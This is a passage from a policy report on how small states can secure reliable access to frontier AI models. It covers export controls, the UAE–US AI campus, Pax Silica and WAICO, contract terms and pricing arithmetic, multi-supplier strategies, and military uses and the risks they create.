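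The developer gets electricity and sites that it may struggle to find at home. Forethought argues that the developer also gets a stronger position in disputes with its own government. Leicht relies on the same effect when he advises states to sign with companies instead of Washington. His reason is that an agreement between governments can collapse in an unrelated dispute. A company with billions of dollars in a foreign data centre would lobby hard for an exemption for its host.

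The June shutdown supports only part of this argument. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to resist the order but obeyed it at once, though its negotiations may have helped to end it. On that evidence, a corporate ally is more likely to shorten a cut-off than to prevent one. Parity is also limited to models on general sale, so a host would have no claim to Mythos or to a model that the developer is withholding from everyone.

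In a crisis, control of the site is split.

| | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Host government | Cut the power, seize the building, and run other models on the chips if it can get past any locks | Run the developer's closed model without its consent |
| Developer | Stop its model remotely and withhold new versions | Remove the chips if the host objects |
| US government | Order the developer to stop, and refuse licences for replacement chips | Switch off an open-weight model that the host has loaded |

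The host can't simply take over the frontier model, because the developer can keep the weights encrypted and hold the key abroad. It could destroy some of the developer's capacity, but that would frighten away every other foreign investor. The host would gain more from using the machines than from threatening to destroy them. With the power and speed assumed earlier for Kimi K3, a 200-megawatt data centre would hold about 85,000 chips, and one percent of them could serve an open-weight model to about 64,000 officials.

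A host state might ask for a small share of the chips, under its own control from the first day, as well as a promise about the frontier model. The share matters particularly to Malaysia, Singapore and the other states under the November chip rule, where an American company may be able to import chips more easily than the government can. But Washington could object to handing over even one percent of the chips, so the host would need US approval before relying on the arrangement.

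### The bargain between the UAE and the United States

The United Arab Emirates has made the largest exchange of this kind. In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents unveiled the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest such project outside the United States. The campus is based on an agreement between the two governments, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, the UAE's national AI company, leads the project's consortium with American partners.

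Abu Dhabi offered money, energy and a useful location. Chatham House writes that in return it became the first international partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres, and gained access to advanced models. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department also let the Abu Dhabi company G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, under strict security and reporting conditions.

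The UAE accepted limits on its relations with China and on what it could do with American technology. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In the 2025 agreement, the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to stop anyone from diverting American chips to other countries. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. The UAE joined the American-led Pax Silica group in January 2026, according to its embassy in Washington.

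Nineteen months after its unveiling, the campus was not yet in service. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Khazna, G42's data-centre company, announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the planned five gigawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was only entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment, and that Khazna was preparing the next stage.

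The rest may differ from the original plan. In September, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the UAE would replace the single ten-square-mile campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target. Hosting another country's most important machines can evidently make the host a target for that country's enemies. The campus could also burden the grid heavily, using as much power at full capacity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

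The United States has the stronger bargaining position because the Emirati side spends first. An Emirati company puts up the buildings in Abu Dhabi, and American officials then decide how many chips may go into them. Those chips need replacing every few years, so the UAE will have to keep asking for licences long after it has paid for the site. In mining, by contrast, the foreign company spends first, and the host country can demand better terms once the mine exists.

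The partnership did not protect the UAE in June either. None of the accounts of the order on Anthropic's models mentions an exemption for the Emirates. This was an early test, because no American company was yet serving customers from the campus. Washington would have more to lose from a similar order once OpenAI depended on Abu Dhabi for a large share of its computing. Chatham House calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state", and its money helped it negotiate. A state without a sovereign wealth fund could copy the arrangement only on a much smaller scale, with less to offer at each renewal.

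### Pax Silica and its rival

States with less to offer can join a group. Two American documents and one Chinese organisation now compete for their signatures.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity Statement | World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | United States | China |
| Began | December 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
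| Signatories | 25 by October 2026 | 35 | 29 founders |
| Main subject | Supply chains for AI, chips and minerals | Light regulation, investment and exports of AI | Cooperation on AI, with a headquarters in Shanghai |

According to Tanner and colleagues, Pax Silica added ten partners at its second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, including Chile, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the initiative as a source of opportunities for European business, but Europeans still could not use Fable on the day the Commission signed.

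Signing did not help because the group's *Pax Silica Declaration* says only that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. It names no model and no remedy if access stops. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which the summit produced, is vaguer. Its signatories hope to expand access to computing and to advance "trusted AI models", but don't promise to supply any.

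Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, did not answer questions about Anthropic at the summit. The National (2026) reports that he defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing advanced models as a way to protect America's partners from attack. This would have offered little reassurance to a partner that wanted Mythos for its own defense.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees Pax Silica as part of an effort to sell American AI technology abroad. Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and find it odd that Canada and Mexico are missing. Bean still defends it. Membership can bring investment and contacts, and the State Department expects to fund three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. A finance ministry should consider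 those benefits, but it should not assume that membership will bring access to frontier models.

China's organisation is newer. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai the following July. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Countries can use most of what China offers so far, including open-weight models, without joining.

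In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) described an American plan to exclude countries that joined both camps. The undated draft of a State Department letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement. Brookings reports that the letter calls the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment, not a "membership subscription", and never names China. Yet neither the Statement nor the Declaration contains a clause against joining other groups. The State Department declined to comment on the draft.

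### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in June, and three weeks later its government helped found WAICO. By late October it was still the only country in both, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. President Tokayev told a conference in Shanghai that no country should "remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

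Kazakhstan's dependence is less balanced than its diplomacy and leans towards the United States. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models build on weights from Meta, and Google plans to run part of its cloud from Astana. China supplies parts of several layers of the AI stack, but RUSI considers the American chips the most important.

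Kazakhstan can offer Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city, in return. Firebird, an American data-centre developer, has signed framework agreements for a site there with 100,000 Nvidia chips and a planned investment of $10 billion. The minister hopes to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027. If that happens, an American company will have a reason to argue against punishing Kazakhstan.

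Washington could make Kazakhstan choose between its two memberships. Delaying the licences for Ekibastuz would be a strong threat, whereas expulsion from Pax Silica would be a weak one because the declaration promises so little. As of RUSI's article in October, Kazakhstan had kept both memberships, and construction of the site continued. A state can therefore belong to both groups for a few months if neither makes it choose, but this doesn't show what would happen if American officials sent the letter.

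### Aligning or hedging

Chatham House describes alignment as full commitment to one superpower in exchange for access, security and lower costs. The state avoids running several incompatible systems, but it relies on its partner staying willing and able to supply it. Hedging means mixing American, Chinese and domestic technology so that the state can switch. A state that hedges needs engineers who can make the parts work together, and it may make every supplier suspicious.

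Tran studies countries that fall between these two choices and calls them technological swing states. They have enough technology and diplomatic freedom to matter to both superpowers without aligning fully with either. South Korea hedges by delaying commitments. In 2024 it sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China while remaining an American ally. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, South Korea won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing American equipment to their Chinese factories.

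Singapore makes separate arrangements for separate tasks, which Tran calls selective alignment. Its cables, data centres and rules for auditing AI are useful to firms from both camps, and it can leave one partnership without abandoning the others. India tries to shape the debate about AI. At the 2023 G20 summit it moved that debate towards development and inclusion, and Tran argues that later negotiations kept some of that language.

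The South Korean waivers are the best evidence that hedging can win something concrete, but they also show its limits, since by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw them. Tran is cautious about causation and does not claim that all three countries planned these strategies. None of the cases concerns access to frontier models, and influence over the wording of a G20 statement, for example, would not have kept Fable available in Delhi.

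The events of June were a more direct test of whether alignment secures access, and even Britain got no exemption. Hedging also had a drawback, because some of Anthropic's foreign partners came under suspicion in Washington over their links to China.

A small state can reduce both risks by signing the American declaration, staying out of WAICO, and keeping a Chinese model on a separate network as a fallback. The draft letter was about membership of rival organisations and contained no request that countries stop running Chinese open-weight models. The state would give up a seat in WAICO, which so far brings little, but would still have a model to use in a shutdown. This would work less well for Kazakhstan, which has a long border with China and reasons beyond AI to stay on good terms with both neighbours and suppliers.

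### States with nothing to bargain with

Many states have no chokepoint, spare electricity, large fund or important market to offer. The Stanford memo acknowledges that it is unclear what leverage they could have in bargaining for frontier access. Charities have begun to arrange agreements between American developers and poorer countries for particular uses, but nobody knows whether these can be expanded. At the UN's meeting on AI in July, the Secretary-General called for guaranteed access for developing countries, but this call does not bind any supplier.

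Small states can gain a little leverage by buying together. Ten governments that each spent $36 million a year would have a joint contract worth $360 million a year, which a developer's sales team would notice, though the American government might not. The Stanford memo warns that Washington could break up such a group by offering its members separate deals.

Some states could build modest bargaining power over several years. Leicht advises looking for a sector that advances in AI must pass through before they have real-world effects. A model may design a drug in a week, but somebody still has to test it on patients. A small country with good medical records and fast, trustworthy approval of trials could become a place where AI companies want to work. Other countries could do the same, so this would do more to attract suppliers than to stop them from leaving.

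Until then, a state without leverage has the same access as any other paying customer and would lose it when they do. It can't make a cut-off less likely, so its money is better spent on a fallback, on staff who can work without AI, and on finishing the most valuable work that needs frontier models while the service lasts.

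## How should a government write the contract?

Even a state with nothing to bargain with signs contracts, and their terms determine what it pays, how much warning it gets and how easily it can leave. Standard terms offer it little protection. Leicht argues that subscriptions and programming interfaces are too unstable for a whole country to rely on, because their terms are set by young companies still experimenting with prices and products. Leicht proposes that governments instead negotiate a framework agreement with each major developer. One part would cover the government's own supply, and the other would guarantee minimum conditions for local companies, so that a forty-person exporter gets terms it could not negotiate alone.

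### Matching the remedy to the risk

Leicht sorts the risks by severity. The supplier may worsen its terms like a predatory software company, ration its supply like the oil cartel OPEC, or cut the state off like Russia. Leicht warns that governments often buy a remedy for the wrong risk. A national data centre is an expensive way to guard against a price rise, and the freedom to change vendors offers little protection from an export order that covers every vendor.

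| Risk | What helps | What doesn't help much |
|---|---|---|
| Worse terms: higher prices or a weaker version | Price limits, a right to new models, software that works with rival suppliers | A national model built to save money |
| Rationing: the supplier is short of chips or prefers other customers | Reserved capacity, suppliers that run models in different places, some chips at home | A low price without a guaranteed quantity |
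| Cut-off: access stops altogether | A tested fallback, assurances from the supplier's government | The same model through a second cloud |

Rationing is the hardest of these to guard against in a contract. Leicht points out that an oil exporter can always invent a technical problem that its contract doesn't cover, and an AI supplier could do the same. A government is safer buying from suppliers that run their models in different places, such as the Gulf, Norway and a local data centre, because one shortage is less likely to affect them all.

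### What a contract cannot prevent

No contract can make an American company disobey the American government. Commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier from doing what the law of its home country forbids, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that most customers had no contractual remedy when Anthropic withdrew its models in June. The customers' continuity plans covered a supplier's failure, but not a withdrawal that the law required and the supplier could not reverse.

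Refunds are a poor substitute for the service. If a state pays $10 million a year for AI that is worth $30 million a year to it, an 18-day outage causes a loss of about $1.5 million, and a refund returns only about $0.5 million. The state would gain more from a clause that releases it from minimum payments as soon as access stops, so it can spend the money on a replacement. The contract can also require the supplier to tell the state about an order immediately if the law allows, to apply for a licence on the state's behalf, and to keep running all models not covered by the order.

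Chips carry the same risk. The November rule that requires licences for Singapore and four other countries took effect the day it was published. It also lets the Commerce Secretary add more countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A government that orders a local data centre should therefore settle in advance who pays if the chips never get a licence.

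Only the supplier's government can promise not to interfere with access. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to seek the kind of assurances that countries negotiate for energy and defence supplies: published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. Nobody has yet obtained all of these assurances for AI, and a state with little leverage would struggle to enforce them.

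### What to ask for

Developers retire old model versions, and software that worked well with one version may fail with the next. A useful clause would require the developer to give six months' notice and keep both versions running for the last three, so that each office can compare them on its own work. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend notice and transition terms only "where these can be obtained", which is realistic because a small customer may not be able to get them.

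A capacity clause needs to state a number, such as the 16,000 tokens a second that served 4,800 officials in the earlier example. A government can measure whether it is getting that amount, but a promise of "priority access" is almost impossible to enforce. The clause should also say that in a shortage the supplier will cut foreign customers' capacity no more than that of comparable domestic customers. An independent accountant could check this without showing the government anyone else's contract.

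Without a right to successor models, a government can end up paying for an old model while everyone else uses a better one. It can ask for the same parity as a country that hosts data centres, with each new model available at the published price from the day it goes on sale in the developer's home country. For restricted models such as Mythos, the contract could at least name the agency that would apply for access.

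A small state can compare the price it is offered with what the American government pays. In September 2026 the American government signed a multi-year agreement that waives the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month for federal, state and local bodies and halves their usage charges, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). At the usual fee, a small state with 50,000 officials would pay $9 million a year for licences that American officials get free. OpenAI would probably refuse to promise a small state the same price as its home government. The state could more realistically ask for a promise to match the best price OpenAI gives any foreign government of similar size.

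Data clauses should cover where and for how long the supplier keeps requests, which subcontractors see them, and whether anyone may train a model on them. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* criticises how little the public knows about how government AI systems, whether built or bought, store and process people's data. A contract can't override an American court order for records from an American company. The best protection is a short retention period, because the supplier can't hand over what it has already deleted.

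A supplier can also change a model without changing its name. The government can ask for a fixed version number and a label on every answer naming the model that produced it. The label matters with products like Fable, which passes some blocked requests to an older model. Developers sometimes have to change a safety filter overnight, so the contract can reasonably let them make the change and report it within a day.

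A national testing institute may need written permission for its tests, which deliberately try to bypass a model's safety measures. OpenAI's customer terms, in a copy published by Carahsoft, which resells software to the American government, forbid customers to do this or to get around usage limits. The terms also restrict the development of competing models, so a state should get explicit consent before using saved answers from its main model to improve its fallback model.

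The exit clause should let the state leave without penalty if the supplier loses the right to serve it, repeatedly misses its capacity target or changes owner. It should require the supplier to return all records in a common format and keep the service running for some months while the state moves to a replacement. Paying monthly also helps, because a government that pays a year in advance may not get its money back if the supplier goes bankrupt.

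Notice, labels and the return of records cost a supplier little, while reserved capacity and price protection are expensive. A small state will probably get the cheap terms if it asks for them clearly, and can save its bargaining for the one expensive term it needs most. That term is probably reserved capacity for a hospital system and the right to new models for a cyber-defence team.

### Changing models without rebuilding everything

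A right to leave the contract is of little use if leaving would break every system that uses the model. Leicht recommends that states build or buy independent "scaffolding", the software around a model, so that they can switch models.

The central piece is a gateway that the government runs itself. Each office's software sends requests to the gateway in one standard format. The gateway chooses a model, translates the request into the format that model accepts, adds the right instructions and records the answer. If 50 applications each connected directly to three models, engineers would maintain 150 connections. With a gateway they maintain 53, and they can move an application to another supplier by changing a setting.

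Some parts of a system are still hard to move to another supplier. If a supplier has fine-tuned its closed model for a tax office, the office can take its training examples elsewhere but not the adapted weights. Many systems search documents by having a model turn each one into a list of numbers. Another supplier's model produces different numbers, so engineers have to process the whole archive again. The gateway also creates risks, because its failure would stop every office at once and its records would attract spies.

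Before each switch, the office should run both models on the same past cases, such as the 200 it already uses to test its fallback. A simple rule is to treat a difference in passes as real if it exceeds twice the square root of the number of cases that only one model passes. Suppose the current model passes 180 cases and the cheaper candidate passes 176. If the current model alone passes 10 cases and the candidate alone passes 6, the limit is 2 × √16 = 8. The actual difference is 4, so it could easily be chance. If the candidate passed only 160, with 25 cases passed by the current model alone and 5 by the candidate alone, the difference of 20 would be well above the limit of about 11.

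A model can score well overall and still make a dangerous mistake. A benefits office might accept four more badly worded letters but not one letter sent to the wrong family. It should list the errors that rule a model out, whatever its score. It could then move a tenth of its real work to the new model for a few weeks before moving the rest.

### How long should the contract last?

A long contract protects a state against rationing and price rises, but it fixes the price of something that is rapidly getting cheaper. If a state pays $10 million a year for three years while the market price of the same capability halves every year, it pays $30 million for what would have cost $17.5 million (10 + 5 + 2.5) bought one year at a time.

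The halving is an assumption. The closest measured rate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite is for the computing needed to reach a given level of performance, which better methods alone halve about every eight months. At that rate each year's price is 35 percent of the last, because

yearly price ratio = 2^(−12 ÷ halving time in months).

| Time for the price to halve | Three one-year contracts | One fixed three-year contract | Extra cost of the fixed price |
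|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $30 million | $30 million | None |
| 24 months | $22.1 million | $30 million | $7.9 million |
| 12 months | $17.5 million | $30 million | $12.5 million |
| 8 months | $14.8 million | $30 million | $15.2 million |

The eight-month figure is only a proxy for price. It describes the computing needed to train a model, and a developer doesn't have to pass its savings on to customers. Prices could also fall faster than the figure suggests, because it leaves out cheaper chips and competition. In the British cyber tests, an open-weight model released four months after a closed one did the same tasks for 60 percent less. That pair implies that the price halves in about three months for a customer that can switch suppliers, but a state that can't switch gets whatever reduction its supplier offers.

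The fixed-price contract also guarantees capacity, which one-year contracts may not. If the service is worth $30 million a year to the state, losing it for all three years would cost $90 million. The extra $15.2 million is worth paying only if the guarantee prevents the loss of at least 17 percent or so of the service, or about two months a year. Where an interruption does harm at a rate of $200 million a year, as it might in a hospital network, preventing about nine days of interruption a year would be enough. This comparison counts only interruptions caused by rationing, because an export order would override the guarantee.

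A government can usually get most of the protection for much less. If it reserves capacity for the essential third of its work for three years and buys the rest annually, it pays $19.9 million at the eight-month rate, about $5 million more than with one-year contracts alone. It could also keep a three-year guarantee but reset the price every year to the market price plus a reservation fee, which would bring the total to $17 million if the fee were 15 percent.

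A third possibility is for the state to commit to a sum of money instead of a price, such as $10 million a year at whatever prices the supplier publishes. The supplier gets steady income, and as prices fall, the state gets 2.8 times as much work in the second year as in the first, and eight times as much in the third. This suits a government that expects to use far more AI. An office with a fixed number of documents to translate would waste money this way and would do better to commit to less.

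A long contract can be reasonable if the state always wants the best model, because prices fall for a fixed level of ability and not for the frontier. If each new frontier model costs about as much as the last, paying $10 million a year for three years, with a right to every successor, is no worse than signing three annual contracts. The translation office should therefore keep its contracts short, while the cyber-defence team can accept a long one if it includes new models.

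### What do existing agreements promise?

Many of the AI agreements that governments have signed promise less than their announcements suggest. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* states that it is "voluntary, not legally binding". It says cooperation "may include" sharing technical information with the UK's AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* has the same disclaimer, and its plans include using Anthropic's data on how people use AI in the economy. The Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic in April that likewise records a "shared understanding and intent".

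Such documents can still be useful, because they give officials a contact in the company and don't stop the state from buying elsewhere. But ministers may mistake them for supply agreements. Privacy International reports that British officials describe their partnerships with AI vendors as "collaborations" rather than "procurement", because they intend to develop the tools further instead of using them off the shelf. A ministry that depends on the resulting tools needs a separate contract with enforceable terms, whatever the partnership is called.

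Some of OpenAI's agreements with countries go further. In May 2026 Malta became the first country with a national-scale partnership under the company's OpenAI for Countries programme, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI offers free ChatGPT Plus access to all Maltese citizens* (2026). Citizens who complete the programme, including those living abroad, get free access to ChatGPT Plus, a consumer subscription. This is a concrete benefit and may well teach people to use AI, but personal chat accounts don't provide hospitals or tax offices with the AI supply they need.

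The government may take on obligations too. OpenAI writes in a document on its approach to security that the programme includes commitments from partner countries to invest in its Stargate data centres in the United States, and that it consults the American officials who oversee export controls. A finance ministry should count any such investment as part of the price and assume that the US government will know about the deal before it is signed.

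The American government has done better as a buyer. Its agreement with OpenAI includes the government's own AI terms and conditions, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees*. The government has also proposed standard terms that would let it use any AI it buys however it likes, according to HSF Kramer. A small state can't dictate terms like this, but it can bring its own draft to the negotiation instead of marking up the supplier's.

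Agreements between governments cover different matters. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* with Britain calls the two governments "Participants", a word diplomats often use in texts they don't intend to be legally binding. Leicht considers the deal perhaps the closest so far to the layered arrangement that middle powers need, but notes that it has stalled. Qatar's deal of November 2026 is more specific. It allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar can use the chips to run any model it can obtain, but an agreement to export chips doesn't oblige any developer to supply a model.

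### The American AI Exports Program

The United States also offers AI in ready-made packages through its American AI Exports Program. Consortia of companies each assemble a package with five layers: chips and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or government. American diplomats then present foreign buyers with what the program calls a "menu" of approved packages. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that the program had received 78 applications by July.

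In November the Commerce Department approved the first 33 consortia for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Salesforce's package, for example, combines its own cloud, data software, AI agents and models with models from other companies.

The rules in the Federal Register (2026) mostly cover who may sell. An American company must lead each consortium, and Americans must normally own and control at least 51 percent of any company that owns the model. A foreign developer's open-weight model can qualify if an American-controlled company installs and supports it, but not if the developer comes from a "country of concern", a category that includes China. A foreign company can supply the models as a "national champion", but only in exceptional cases and for its home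 country. This exception could help France or South Korea, which have developers, but not a state without one.

Approval brings a consortium faster review of its export licences and help in finding government finance, but doesn't guarantee the licences or the finance. The rules set no minimum period of supply and give the buyer no remedy if supply stops, so any protection has to come from the buyer's own contract. Woodward and Rogoyski see the packages as a chance to demand enforceable guarantees of continuity, because they show that the American government is willing to formalise these relationships.

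Analysts disagree about how much difference the programme will make. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in China, predicts that the packages will simplify buyers' decisions but give Washington indirect influence over computing abroad. It links the packages to a draft American rule, withdrawn in March, that would have tied the largest chip purchases to investment in the United States. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry that the programme will merely approve deals companies would have made anyway. If they are right, a buyer gains little from the official label.

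Faster licensing could still matter to a country such as Malaysia that now needs permission for advanced chips. The main danger is lock-in, because a state that takes all five layers from one group can't use a competing supplier to bargain for better terms. The rules don't require a buyer to take every layer, and in a second phase that opened on 30 November, companies can apply with a smaller package for a particular deal. A government could therefore buy chips and security through the programme and remain free to choose its model. It should also get written confirmation that running a Chinese model on a separate network doesn't breach the package's security terms.

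### European rules

The European Union is trying to influence buyers instead of suppliers. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, published in June 2026, would give public bodies criteria other than price to consider when they buy cloud and AI services. Brookings calls it a small step in the right direction that may not change many purchases. World trade rules and the EU's own procurement law limit how far governments can discriminate against foreign suppliers, though both have exceptions for security. Brookings would have governments use those exceptions more boldly and commit a fixed share of their spending in areas such as telecommunications and defence.

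| Instrument | What it obliges the supplier to do |
|---|---|
| British memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing that a court could enforce |
| Australian memorandum with Anthropic | Cooperate, as a statement of intent |
| Malta's agreement with OpenAI | Give subscriptions to citizens who complete the programme |
| American government's agreement with OpenAI | Charge no licence fee and half price for usage, under the buyer's AI terms |
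| American AI Exports Program | Nothing towards a foreign buyer until they sign a contract |
| Qatar's deal with the United States | Nothing for developers; it lets companies export chips |
| Proposed European act | No duty to supply; it would guide public buyers |

A rule that favours local suppliers can help a European cloud company win customers, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will have a frontier model to offer. The buyer still needs a contract with a foreign developer to get one.

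### One supplier or several?

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to have an open-weight model as a fallback. They point out that the United States follows similar advice. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national-security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

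A second supplier helps less if both suppliers tend to fail at the same time. Suppose each is unavailable for 2 percent of the year, or about seven days. If their failures were unrelated, both would be down together for only three and a half hours a year. But if half of each supplier's downtime came from a shared cause, such as an American order covering both, they would be down together for nearly four days. A second American developer would have helped in June, when the order named only Anthropic's models, but would not help if an order covered both developers.

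If the service is worth $30 million a year, saving a little over three days of service is worth about $0.3 million. A second security review, more testing, more staff training and a smaller volume discount could easily cost $0.5 million. On these figures, reliability alone doesn't justify a second supplier. Competition might, because a supplier that knows its customer can leave next month has a reason to offer a better price. A 5 percent discount on a $10 million contract would cover the full $0.5 million.

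The state could give one supplier nine-tenths of its work and a second supplier the rest, which would keep the second connection tested and the threat to leave the first believable. Either company could leak confidential text sent to both, so the second supplier should get less sensitive work. For services that can't stop, an open-weight model on the state's own machines is a better second source, even though it costs more.

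### Buying with other states

Small states that buy together gain a little more bargaining power and can share the work of negotiating. Ten governments need only one good set of lawyers to draft the contract and one team to test the models, and many of the 200 test cases for a common task such as summarising would be useful to all of them.

Sharing reserved capacity can save money too. Suppose each of ten states uses 100 units of capacity on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and wants to reserve two standard deviations above the average. Separately, they would reserve 160 units each, or 1,600 in total. If their demand varies independently, they could share a reserve with the same margin of two standard deviations, which would take 1,000 + 2 × 30 × √10, or about 1,190 units. That is about a quarter less.

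The saving disappears if all ten states need their full share at once, as they could after a cyberattack on a common supplier. The agreement should therefore guarantee each member a minimum, perhaps its normal 100 units, and share only the reserve above that.

Joint buying is slower, and members have to agree on security rules before they can agree on a supplier. They can avoid some delay by negotiating one framework and signing separate contracts under it. Separate contracts also prevent a dispute over one member from ending the others' service. The contract has to name every government that may use it, since terms like those Carahsoft publishes forbid customers from passing their access keys to third parties.

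Brookings suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea open their public tenders to one another's suppliers. A company with binding orders from several governments could borrow against that income and expand before it had other customers. This would help more with industrial AI than with frontier models, which these governments would still have to buy from the same few developers.

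## How do defence needs change the choice?

Armed forces and intelligence services buy frontier models from the same few developers as civilian agencies do, but an ordinary contract protects them less because they work with secret data, an enemy may attack the machines they rely on, and their supplier or its government may object to an operation while it is under way. Even the United States faced these problems in 2026, when it used its own companies' models in a war.

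### What the models do in a war

The best-documented military use is in the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one map, where an officer can pick a target, choose a weapon and order a strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. After 38 days they had hit more than 13,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

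Maven combines narrow AI with general-purpose models. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in pictures. The large language model, which has been Anthropic's Claude, lets officers ask questions in plain English, find patterns across thousands of possible targets and develop possible plans. CSIS cites an unnamed official who said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests that much of the gain comes from narrow models, which a small state could train on its own pictures and keep.

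Small armies are short of staff, so they have an obvious reason to want a system like Maven. In American exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. Intelligence services are short of staff too. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites reports from several news organisations that American forces also used Claude for intelligence assessments and battle simulations.

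Speed also leaves less time to catch mistakes. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that AI tools may displace human consideration as they become normal across defence ministries. On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. The Arms Control Association cites a New York Times report that American investigators found the United States responsible. Whatever part software played in that strike, a state that buys a faster targeting system still has to supply people to check the targets.

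### Secret networks

An intelligence service usually can't send its questions to a developer's machines, as a tax office can, because the questions are secret. The developer can instead install its closed model inside the government's classified network. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to do this for the Pentagon, which then found it hard to switch. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another model to its secret systems took a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for these networks.

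A small state would struggle to get the same arrangement. The developer would have to put its most valuable file on a foreign government's machines, where spies might steal it, and American officials would probably want a say in the decision. The state could more easily run an open-weight model on its own secret network.

NATO allies can also use Maven itself, but the United States may then decide which model is inside it. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it told its suppliers to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work. An ally whose officers had learned to work with Claude through Maven could have to retrain them because of a dispute it had no part in.

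### Attacks on data centres

In early March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region lost service. Kahn reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was a target because such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its work, including its use of Claude, on Amazon's cloud, but it isn't known whether the strikes interrupted any of it.

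Cloud companies protect customers from fires and power cuts by spreading their data over several sites in the same region. The March strikes disabled two of Amazon's three groups of sites in the UAE at once, so this protection failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Amazon told customers to restore their systems from backups elsewhere. At the end of April it still expected repairs to take several months (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*).

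The attacks continued. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles. *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (The New York Sun, 2026) reports that satellite images supported the claim of a strike. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some customers had permanently lost data by September.

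A government that keeps all its data at home to protect its sovereignty has nothing to restore from if an enemy destroys its data centres. It needs an encrypted copy in a distant, friendly country, and servers there that can run its essential services.

Civilian and military customers also share buildings, so a hospital's records may be stored in a building that an enemy considers a military target. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) proposes that companies run military work on separate sites under separate legal entities, which would strengthen the civilian sites' protection under the laws of war. Separation would cost a small state more, and an enemy might ignore it, but it would at least remove the reason that Iran gave.

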